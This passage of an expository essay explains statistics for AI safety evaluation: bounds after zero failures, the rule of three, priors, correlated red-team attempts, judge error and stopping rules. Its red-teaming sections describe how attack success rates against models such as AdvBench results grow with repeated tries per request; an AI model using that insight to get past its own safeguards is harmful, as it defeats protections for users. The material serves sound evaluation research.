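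NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman responded on practical grounds in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (2019). They compare the situation to two cars in a large car park, which are probably not next to each other, although nobody has evidence that they are far apart. The analysts accept that a low probability from poor data does not prove safety, but they do not think it justifies a manoeuvre. Operators already accept the risk from a much larger number of debris fragments that nobody can track. In the analysts' records of poorly tracked approaches, the overlap rule would have required action 335 times one day before the closest approach, compared with 33 times under the existing rule.

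Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, found an even larger gap when they counted all approaches. For spacecraft 600 to 800 km up, the existing rule flagged about one event per spacecraft per year at the one-day mark, while a version of the overlap rule flagged 78. Almost none of these approaches would have ended in a collision. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, concede that the sum of the calculated probabilities may not match the long-run frequency of collisions.

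Balch and colleagues ask how often the method would raise an alarm if a collision were coming, while a bettor asks how often a collision is coming when the method gives a particular probability. If the prior matches the real mix of close approaches, tickets priced at 0.995 pay out 99.5% of the time, even though the method never warns of the rare collisions. That is good enough for betting small sums on many approaches, but it is a poor way to protect a satellite because the losses all come from collisions the method cannot detect.

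### What the theorem means for a failure rate

A single failure rate is fairly safe from false confidence if the prior is weak. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) shows for normal data that false confidence affects the complements of convex sets, such as "outside this circle", but not statements that divide the possible values along a straight line. "The failure rate is below 14%" is a statement of the second kind. If the true rate is exactly 14%, the statement is false, and a uniform prior with 20 trials gives it a posterior probability above 95% in only 4.9% of tests. The developer's prior does not offer this protection, as its certainty about a rate below 1% showed.

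Comparisons between models need more care. Carmichael and Williams find the worst cases when the quantity of interest is a non-linear combination of several unknowns. In one example, the true ratio of two means is 10, and each mean is small compared with the noise. With 100 observations of each, the posterior gives less than 5% probability to the range from 6 to 14 in more than 80% of data sets. A claim that a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one is also about a ratio, and when either test has few failures, there is similar reason to distrust the posterior.

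### Quoting a range of prices

The evaluator can choose a set of reasonable priors instead of defending a single one, and report the lowest and highest ticket prices they give. The evaluator would buy the ticket at the lowest price or less, sell it at the highest price or more, and decline to bet in between.

Suppose everyone agrees that the prior's average rate should be between 1% and 30% but disagrees about how many trials the prior should be worth. The table shows the resulting ranges after 1 failure in 20 trials, for the ticket on the Clopper-Pearson interval and for another ticket that pays if the rate is below 10%.

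| Prior worth | Rate between 0.13% and 24.9% | Rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trials | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| 10 trials | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| 100 trials | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

The choice of average hardly affects the probability to bet on the wide interval until the priors carry more weight than the test. The probability that the rate is below 10% is much more sensitive to that choice, and a release decision is more likely to depend on a statement like that. An evaluator who reports only the probability for the wide interval could give the impression that the prior is unimportant.

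A range of priors does not remove false confidence, because all the priors in the range may share the same fault. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) argues that calibration for every statement requires giving up single probabilities. Martin and colleagues describe one way to do this, which works with the Clopper-Pearson interval. Each failure rate gets a plausibility of 1 minus the confidence level at which the interval just reaches that rate. The low price for a bet on a statement is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any rate that would make it false.

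This gives a range of 0.95 to 1.00 for the ticket on 0.13% to 24.9%, which agrees with the earlier finding that 0.95 is a safe price for buying but too low for selling. For the ticket on a rate below 10%, the range is 0.22 to 1.00. These ranges require no prior, and the lower end reaches 0.95 for a false statement in at most 5% of tests. But they ignore everything the evaluator knows about similar models, and will usually be too wide to settle a decision.

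Suppose a release rule requires a probability of at least 0.90 that the failure rate is below 10%. With priors worth 2 trials, every probability in the table's range is too low, so evaluators don't need to agree on the average. With priors worth 10 trials, only some of the probabilities are high enough, so the evaluator needs more trials, or records from similar models that justify one end of the range.

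## What do trials with no failures show?

Twenty trials without a failure are strong evidence against a failure rate of 30% but almost no evidence against a rate of 1%. The exact 95% upper bound on the rate is 13.9%, and a bettor with a uniform prior gets nearly the same bound. But the probability a bettor assigns to the model never failing can be anything from 0 to almost 1, depending on the bettor's prior.

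### The exact bound and the rule of three

Call a trial clean if it shows no failure. Under the binomial model, one trial is clean with probability 1 − θ, and all n trials are clean with probability (1 − θ)^n. At a failure rate of 10%, 20 trials are all clean 12% of the time, and at 20% the figure is 1.2%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

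For 20 trials, this upper limit is 13.9%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 failures ends higher, at 16.8%, because it is two-sided and allows at most a 2.5% chance, rather than 5%, of ending below the true failure rate.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small θ the logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ. The equation then becomes nθ ≈ 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, with examples such as a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal accident.

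| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The approximation is always a little too high, so it is cautious. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for more than 30 patients. The paper addressed surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from the new keyhole operations.

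Hanley and Lippman-Hand also considered a new contrast agent for radiology scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the old risk. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the absence of reactions is weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

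The rule's 95% limit of 3/n on the failure rate implies a limit of 3 on the average number of failures in tests of n trials. The count in any one test varies around that average, so 3 is not a 95% limit on the number of failures in a second test of the same size. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, put the confidence in a limit of 3 for the second test at between 87.5% and 93.75% when the tests are large, and suggest a limit of 4 instead.

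### What the 95% covers

The procedure that gives an upper bound of 13.9% after 20 trials with no failures gives 21.6% after 1 failure, 28.3% after 2, and so on up to 100% after 20. If the true failure rate is 13.9% or less, all of these bounds are at or above it, so coverage is 100%. If the true rate is 14%, the bound is too low only when none of the 20 trials fail, which happens 4.9% of the time, so coverage is 95.1%. At higher rates, coverage varies but never falls below 95%.

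The 5% is therefore the probability that a model with a failure rate of 13.9% has no failures in 20 trials, not the probability that a model with no failures has a rate above 13.9%. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 trials on each of 100 models, of which 95 fail 15% of the time and 5 fail 1% of the time. On average, 3.7 models in the first group and 4.1 in the second will have no failures. So 47% of the models with no failures have a rate above the bound, even though the bound has its full 95% coverage.

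The evaluator also has to choose the one-sided bound before the test. If they report the two-sided interval when there are failures but switch to the one-sided bound of 13.9% when there are none, they lose the 95% guarantee. At a true rate of 14%, the reported range misses the true rate after 0 failures and after 7 or more, so its coverage is 93.6%.

### Prices for the same 20 trials

With a uniform prior, the posterior for the failure rate after n trials with no failures is Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that the rate exceeds t is (1 − t)^(n + 1). The 95% posterior limit is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or 13.3% for 20 trials. This equals the 95% confidence bound for 21 clean trials, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra clean trial. A ticket that pays 1 if the rate is at most 13.9%, the 95% confidence bound for 20 clean trials, is worth 0.96.

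Whether the two limits agree depends on the prior, so the usual misreading of the bound is not always harmless. Tuyl and colleagues find that among the common default priors, only the uniform and one due to Arnold Zellner are consistent with the rule of three. The table compares the uniform prior with three priors from earlier examples: the Jeffreys prior, the prior based on similar models that fail about once in 100 trials, and the hostile critic's prior, which averages 30%.

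| Prior | 95% upper limit after 20 clean trials | Probability that the next trial fails | Price of a ticket on a rate of at most 13.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.3% | 4.5% | 0.96 |
| Jeffreys | 9.0% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.00 |
| Beta(30, 70) | 32% | 25% | below 0.01 |

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to using default priors when trials show no failures. Both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior belong to the family Beta(a, a), which puts more probability near 0 and 1 as a gets smaller. Trials with no failures remove the probability near 1 and leave the probability near 0. An analyst can therefore bring the upper limit as close to zero as desired by choosing a small enough a, with a prior that doesn't look biased towards safety. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors are not really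 noninformative here and that the analyst should use actual knowledge.

The uniform prior's 4.5% probability of failure on the next trial comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of another success after r successes in n trials at (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 clean trials, the next is clean with probability 21/22 and fails with probability 1/22. The probability of failure is about a third of the upper bound because it averages over all the failure rates that remain possible, many of them close to zero. The probability that the next 20 trials are all clean is 21/41, so with this prior a second test of the same size has almost an even chance of at least one failure.

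An evaluator who needs the probability of a failure should not substitute the upper bound to be safe, because doing so can make a danger seem less likely than it is. Winkler and colleagues describe a case from one of their own families. A newborn, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects 1 baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate is at the rule-of-three limit, 3 in 13,000, the probability that Casey has the disorder is just under 2%. Combining expert advice with the 13,000 results gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raises the probability to 5.3%.

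For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with the old agent's average risk and a 95% probability that the new risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit was 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. But the beta distribution that fits those two requirements, Beta(0.042, 27.96), gives about 80% probability to a risk below 1 in 10,000 before any patient has received the agent. The upper limit is low in large part because of this strong prior belief that reactions are very rare, which someone who agreed with the average and the 0.75% figure might not share.

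### Putting weight on a rate of exactly zero

A uniform prior gives each value of θ a probability of zero, including θ = 0, so no number of trials without a failure can persuade someone with this prior that a model never fails. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) reconstruct in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. He put half of the prior probability on "never fails" and spread the other half evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1.

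A model that never fails is certain to pass all 20 trials. If the failure rate θ comes from the uniform half of the prior, the probability of 20 passes is the average of (1 − θ)^20 over all rates, which is 1/21. Twenty passes are therefore 21 times as probable under "never fails", so even odds become 21 to 1 and the posterior probability of "never fails" is 21/22. The next trial can fail only if "never fails" is false, which has probability 1/22, and in that case it fails with Laplace's probability of 1/22. The overall probability that it fails is 1/22 × 1/22, or about 0.2%. Since more than 95% of the posterior is on a failure rate of zero, the 95% upper limit on the rate is zero.

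If the prior weight on "never fails" is w, the posterior weight after n trials with no failures is w(n + 1)/(wn + 1), and the probability that the next trial fails is (1 − w)/((n + 2)(wn + 1)). Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that Haldane's printed version of the second formula has 1 in place of 1 − w, so it gives a nonzero probability of failure even when w is 100%.

| Prior weight on "never fails" | Weight after 20 clean trials | Probability that the next trial fails | Probability that the next 1,000 trials are clean |
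|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 19% |
| 10% | 70% | 1.4% | 71% |
| 50% | 95.5% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.02% | 99.5% |

The value of the ticket on "never fails" ranges from 0 to 0.995 in this table, even though every row uses the same 20 trials. The value of the ticket on a rate of at most 13.9% ranges only from 0.96 to nearly 1, because the trials are informative about rates that high.

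The 21/22 probability that the model never fails also depends on the other half of the prior. A uniform distribution puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, which makes 20 clean trials very unlikely and so favors "never fails". If the other half is Beta(1, 99), 20 clean trials are only 1.2 times as probable under "never fails", and its posterior probability is 55% instead of 95.5%. If the alternative is a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of "never fails" rises only from 50% to 50.5%. Twenty clean trials are therefore little evidence that a model never fails rather than rarely fails.

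### Will the sun always rise?

Philosophers have argued over this kind of prior since the eighteenth century, mostly using the sunrise as their example. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the debate. David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would appear ridiculous. Laplace later took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day.

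Many writers have mocked this bet, but Laplace's figure was for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises. He went on to say that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan likewise called such probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge may increase.

The rule gives much lower probabilities for longer periods. On Laplace's data, the probability that the sun rises every day for another 4,000 years is 0.56, and the probability that it always rises is zero. The philosopher C. D. Broad derived a similar result in 1918 for draws from a finite collection, and many readers took it as a fatal defect in attempts to base induction on probability. Within a year, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested putting some prior weight on "always" and "never". If "always" starts with half the weight,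 its probability after Laplace's count of sunrises is above 0.999999.

So the same sunrises support a probability of zero or of nearly one. Zabell argues that leaving out the extra weight is not neutral, because it amounts to certainty that an exception will come. This is a good reason not to treat the uniform prior's zero as a finding, but it doesn't settle how much weight to use, and more sunrises would not help much with that. Astronomers are almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow and equally certain that it will not always rise, because they know how stars work and expect the sun to burn out in several billion years.

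An evaluator with 20 clean trials is in a similar position. A language model usually chooses its words by random draws, which give many unlikely replies a small probability, so a failure rate of exactly zero is hard to defend from the model's behaviour alone. It is easier to defend if something outside the model makes the failure impossible. For example, an agent with no access to a payment system cannot make a payment. The missing access is then the evidence for "never", and the clean trials add little. A single genuine failure reduces the probability of "never fails" to zero, whatever value below 100% it started with.

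### How much a clean benchmark is worth

Most safety benchmarks have hundreds of prompts, but the failures that worry evaluators most may be much rarer than 1 in 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure formulas to such tests. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company with a commercial interest in how developers test their systems. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and anyone can check it.

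One of the benchmarks is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful reply to 1 request in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance (0.999^520) of getting through all 520 without one. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the chance is only 0.5%, and 299 clean trials are enough to bring it below 5%. By the same calculation, 299 is the smallest number of clean trials that puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate below 1%. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews are at least that large, but none has the 2,995 trials needed for a bound below 1 in 1,000.

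Kaur calls these figures "false certification" probabilities, but each is the probability of seeing no failures if the failure rate has a given value. It is not the probability that the failure rate has that value once a test has shown no failures. The same is true of the 5% behind the upper bound.

To measure what a clean result is worth, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at a worrying rate divided by its probability at an acceptable rate. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. With a worrying rate p and an acceptable rate half as high, the ratio after n clean trials is

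((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n.

A ratio near 1 means the result hardly changes the odds. The table applies the formula to AdvBench for someone who initially considers the two rates equally likely.

| Worrying harm rate | Probability of 520 clean trials | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the worrying rate, starting from 50% | Trials needed for a clean-test probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 299 |
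| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 44% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49% | 29,956 |

The worrying failure rate can still have a probability well above 5% after the trials pass the 5% standard. Someone who began with even odds between failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 would still give the higher rate a probability of 18% after 299 clean trials. For the evaluator with 20 clean trials, that probability falls only from 50% to 47%.

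Kaur also argues that seeing no failures can be stronger evidence than seeing one, for example by a factor of 1.4 with 520 trials and a worrying rate of 1 in 100. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the lower rate of 1 in 200. A model with the worrying rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so even one failure is fewer than expected. When the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, seeing no failures still favours the lower rate, but a single failure favours the worrying rate and is the stronger evidence.

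For very rare harms, Kaur calculates a rate below which no benchmark of feasible size can help much. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials and wants a result with no failures to at least halve the odds of the worrying rate, that rate must be above about 1.4 in 100,000. Ten times as many trials would make this threshold ten times lower. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is rarer than the threshold, since nobody has good estimates. Even for harms that rare, a benchmark with no failures still gives a valid upper bound on the rate, which for AdvBench is 0.57%. But someone who already believed the rate was far below 0.57% learns almost nothing from that bound.

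Halving the odds is only an example standard. Kaur derives the appropriate one from the prior odds and how bad each wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials for a worrying rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the worrying rate needs a ratio of only 0.1, which takes 458 clean trials for a rate of 1 in 100. The number of clean trials needed to justify a release therefore depends on the prior, although the upper bound does not.

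The 13.9% bound, Laplace's 1/22 and Kaur's ratios all assume independent trials with the same failure rate. In the earlier extreme case of 4 prompts run 5 times each, 20 trials without a failure would count as only 4, and the upper bound would rise to 52.7%.

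## What can a single red-team campaign support?

A red team tries to make an AI model misbehave, and a campaign is one team's organised effort using one set of methods. A single campaign can prove that a behaviour is possible and estimate how often that team's attempts succeed. It gives very little information about how often another team would succeed, so an interval for that rate must rely on assumptions or earlier campaigns.

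### What would a repetition be?

Suppose a team writes 10 prompts and runs each one 20 times. An attempt succeeds if the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and 20 of the 200 attempts succeed. The team's success rate is the model's failure rate under these attempts, and the obvious estimate of it is 10%.

Coverage is a probability over repeated data sets, so an interval around that 10% has no definite coverage until someone defines a repetition. If a repetition means running the same 10 prompts again, only the model's random choice of words changes, and the true value is the average success rate of those 10 prompts. If it means the same team writing 10 new prompts, the true value is an average over all the prompts that team might have written. If it means a different team taking over, the methods and skill change too, and the true value is an average over teams.

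A developer can repeat the same prompts to check whether an update fixed known problems, but when deciding on a release, the developer has to account for outsiders bringing their own prompts and methods.

### Why related attempts count for less

The three kinds of repetition lead to different intervals because attempts that share a prompt or a team tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose m attempts each have variance v and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to r·v. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

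(v/m) · (1 + (m − 1)r).

Independent attempts would have a variance of v/m, so the factor 1 + (m − 1)r measures how much correlation between attempts increases the variance. The interval widens by the square root of this factor. Survey statisticians call the factor the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work.

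With 200 attempts and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so the campaign carries as much information as about 10 independent attempts (200/20.9). Running more attempts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With 2,000 attempts it would still be just under 10. In the earlier example of 4 prompts run 5 times each, the correlation within a prompt was 1, so the 20 trials counted as 4.

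Measured correlations are often higher than 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Repeated judgments of the same answer by a model add even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, which made them equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

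The table applies the formula to the campaign with 20 successes in 200 attempts. The calculation uses the borrowed correlation of 0.258 for attempts that share a prompt and an assumed correlation of 0.1 for attempts that share a team. The intervals come from the Wilson formula, with the effective number of attempts in place of n.

| What changes in a repetition | True value | Effective attempts | Approximate 95% interval |
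|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's replies | Average over these 10 prompts | 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| The prompts | Average over this team's possible prompts | 34 | 3.7% to 24.4% |
| The team | Average over teams | 9.6 | 1.7% to 41.2% |

The last row is somewhat optimistic because it ignores the extra correlation within prompts. A correlation of 0.1 is also stronger than it sounds. If teams succeed 10% of the time on average, this correlation means their success rates have a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. If the rates follow a beta distribution, 95% of teams would have rates between about 0.2% and 35%.

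### How much do teams differ?

The evaluator can estimate the correlation within prompts from the campaign's own data, by checking whether success rates differ across the 10 prompts by more than chance would produce. Estimating the correlation within teams would require more than one team, and the campaign had only one. Its 20 successes in 200 attempts are consistent with every team succeeding 10% of the time, but also with most teams succeeding 2% or 40% of the time and this one being unusual.

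*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some guidance on the size of the differences. The researchers ran 22,500 automated attempts against five models, keeping the attacking model and method fixed and varying only the instructions, which they adapted from five real red-team exercises and three areas of risk. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success rate p, the standard deviation was 0.14 between instruction templates and 0.21 between areas of risk, or 0.26 combined, compared with 0.27 between the models under attack.

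Real teams surely differ by more than that, since they also differ in skill and methods. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which AI agents tried to break into the same vulnerable computer system. One agent fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and another in 56%. These rates are 1.5 apart in log-odds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1 between attackers. This estimate is crude because it uses only two attackers, and breaking into software is a different task from making a model misbehave.

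A bettor can turn such figures into a price. Suppose the log-odds of teams' success rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the bettor starts with no view about its centre. After one campaign with 20 successes in 200 attempts, the best guess for another team's log-odds is the observed value, −2.2. The variance of that guess is

0.056 + 2τ².

The 0.056 is the sampling error of 200 attempts, which the calculation treats as independent for this team. The τ² appears twice because each team may differ from the average. One ticket in the table below pays 1 if the other team's success rate is between 6.6% and 14.9%, the interval for the same 10 prompts. The other ticket pays 1 if that rate is below 20%.

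| Assumed spread between teams (τ) | 95% range for another team's rate | Price of 6.6% to 14.9% | Price of below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% to 15.0% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.26 | 4.5% to 20.7% | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.7% to 65% | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Only a bettor who thinks all teams are alike should pay 0.95 for the first ticket. Someone who gives equal probability to spreads of 0.26 and 1 would pay 0.48. The campaign's 10% result would not change those probabilities, because someone with no view about the average would consider it equally likely under either spread.

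A bettor can use a prior for τ instead of picking particular values. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that gives the spread between benchmark items an exponential prior with a mean of 1 in log-odds. Using the same prior for the spread between teams gives betting probabilities of about 0.43 and 0.80.

Earlier campaigns are a better source, but you need many of them. Suppose five teams had success rates of 4%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 30% against similar models. The standard deviation of their log-odds is 0.86, but a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 2.5.

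### Comparing success rates

Many red-team reports compare success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when such comparisons are meaningful. It treats a reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as a success, which harmful requests are of interest and how common each is, and the conditions under which the team works.

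They then give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. The second, which they call measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately measures its own probability.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31% against the same model. The researchers generated one reply per request for the older method, but 392 for the new one, of which they scored the most promising. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates measure different things. Comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

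The average rate of harmful replies and the number of tries per request aren't enough to calculate the share of requests that get at least one harmful reply. Suppose two models both give a harmful reply 10% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of doing so on each try, whatever the request, while the second always does so for one request in ten and never for the rest. After 50 tries per request, the first model has given at least one harmful reply to 99.5% of requests and the second to 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they repeated part of the published study. The average rate per reply stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries varied widely.

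They also sent 160 unaltered requests to one model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method reached 88% on that model and many were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of those methods' apparent strength may come from the number of tries.

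Measurement validity can fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. If the true rate is α, the expected reported rate is

(share of successes detected) · α + (share of non-successes wrongly flagged) · (1 − α).

In one of their illustrations, two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of non-successes for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. With 200 independent attempts on each model, the two 95% intervals would not overlap. More attempts would narrow the intervals without removing the false difference.

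A high success rate also does not show that a model is unsafe if the requests are not clearly harmful. Of the 160 supposedly harmful requests, between 31% and 52% succeeded on the first try without any attack, depending on the model. Some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the policy they were meant to violate, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests.

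None of this affects a campaign meant to find examples of failure, because one correctly scored success proves that the model can fail, whatever distribution the team was sampling from.

### Stopping at the first success

A team that is looking for examples may well stop when it finds one. Suppose two teams each have 1 success in 20 attempts, but one planned 20 attempts and the other planned to continue until its first success. As in the earlier example of a test that stops at its first failure, the probabilities of the two results differ only by a constant factor:

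20 · θ(1 − θ)^19 and θ(1 − θ)^19.

The two teams' results therefore lead to the same posterior.

The confidence intervals differ because they depend on results that might have occurred but did not. The first team's Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.13% to 24.9%. The second team's runs from 0.13% to 17.6%, the success rate at which 19 straight failures have a probability of 2.5%. A bettor with a uniform prior would assign a probability of 0.98 to the first range and 0.91 to the second, whichever plan the team had followed. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* makes the same point about a physics experiment, where anyone who follows the likelihood principle would bet the same amount under either plan.

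The likelihood principle holds that results with proportional likelihoods are equivalent as evidence about θ. It implies that the reason for stopping an experiment is irrelevant, but that reason can change the result of a significance test. In a textbook example from *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an experiment gives 3 successes in 12 trials. If the true rate were one half, a result at least this low would have a probability of 7.3% under a plan to run 12 trials and 3.3% under a plan to stop at the third success. Only the second plan gives a significant result at the usual 5% level.

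The statistician L. J. Savage heard the argument for ignoring stopping rules from George Barnard in 1952. In remarks reprinted in *Barnard's Birthday* (2013), Savage recalled being scandalised by an idea "so patently wrong", and later could scarcely believe that anyone resisted an idea "so patently right". The argument is appealing in the red-team campaign because both teams made 20 attempts and got the same replies, and the model's behaviour did not depend on what either team would have done next.

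The case against the principle is that some stopping rules are designed to mislead. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2013) discusses a researcher who keeps sampling until the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true mean is zero and the data are normal, checking once gives such a result 5% of the time. Checking five times at equal intervals raises the chance of at least one such result to 14%, and checking ten times raises it to 19%. A researcher who can keep sampling indefinitely is certain to get one eventually. Mayo holds that judging how well the data support a claim requires considering how often the method would have supported it wrongly.

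The researcher can also make a Bayesian's 95% credible interval exclude zero if the Bayesian uses a flat prior, because for a normal mean that interval is the same as the usual confidence interval. The usual reply is that someone who takes a mean of exactly zero seriously should give it some prior weight. The data are then much less likely to mislead them. If the mean really is zero, the probability that the data ever become 20 times more likely under the alternative than under a mean of zero is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues.

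This reply works only if someone believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show that the protection can fail when researchers use default or convenient priors, as they do in most practical applications of Bayesian hypothesis tests. The stopping rule must also carry no information about θ beyond what the results provide. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) gives the mathematical condition. A rule based on the results so far or on an unrelated budget satisfies it, but stopping because a colleague has privately reported many successes does not. A bettor who knows that the team stopped for that reason should take it into account.

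There is also a dispute over whether frequentists can consistently reject the likelihood principle. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that it follows from two ideas many of them accept, including Cox's advice to condition on the instrument that took the measurement. Mayo argues that the proof fails, and Philip Dawid replied that Birnbaum's version of that advice differed from Mayo's. *Strong Likelihood Principle* (2026) argues that the principle has no distinctive content once the likelihood is properly defined.

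The Bayesian side has the better case for how to price a bet. If the failure rate θ is drawn from the bettor's prior, posterior probabilities match long-run frequencies under any stopping rule that uses only the results. But a developer who promises 95% coverage at every failure rate is making a different guarantee, and whether it holds depends on the stopping rule.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

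A team can avoid specifying its stopping rule by using an interval whose coverage is guaranteed under every possible rule. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) describes this as a sacrifice frequentists make to obey the likelihood principle, and as unnecessary when the stopping rule is known. In a red-team campaign the rule often isn't known, since a team may stop because it got bored, ran out of money or found something alarming.

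The standard tool is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every attempt. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, contrast it with an ordinary confidence interval, whose guarantee holds separately for each sample size. A 95% confidence sequence C₁, C₂, … satisfies

P( θ is in Cₙ for every n | θ ) ≥ 0.95.

With at least 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true rate, and so does whichever interval the team stops at.

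A simple construction starts from Wassily Hoeffding's inequality. For a fixed number of attempts n, the observed share plus or minus √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) has coverage of at least 1 − α. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) turns this into a confidence sequence by dividing a 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes. The part for sample size n is 0.05 · 6/(π²n²), which is 3.0% for n = 1 and 0.8% for n = 2, and the parts for all sample sizes add up to 5%.

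| Attempts | Half-width, fixed number | Half-width, any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.4 points | 50.4 points |
| 200 | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 7.0 points |

Betting gives tighter confidence sequences. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas imagine a separate game for each candidate success rate. In the game for 40%, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the result of each attempt beforehand, at odds that would be fair if 40% were the true rate. One classical strategy uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the probability that the next attempt succeeds. A success then multiplies the gambler's capital by that probability divided by 0.4, and a failure multiplies it by one minus that probability, divided by 0.6.

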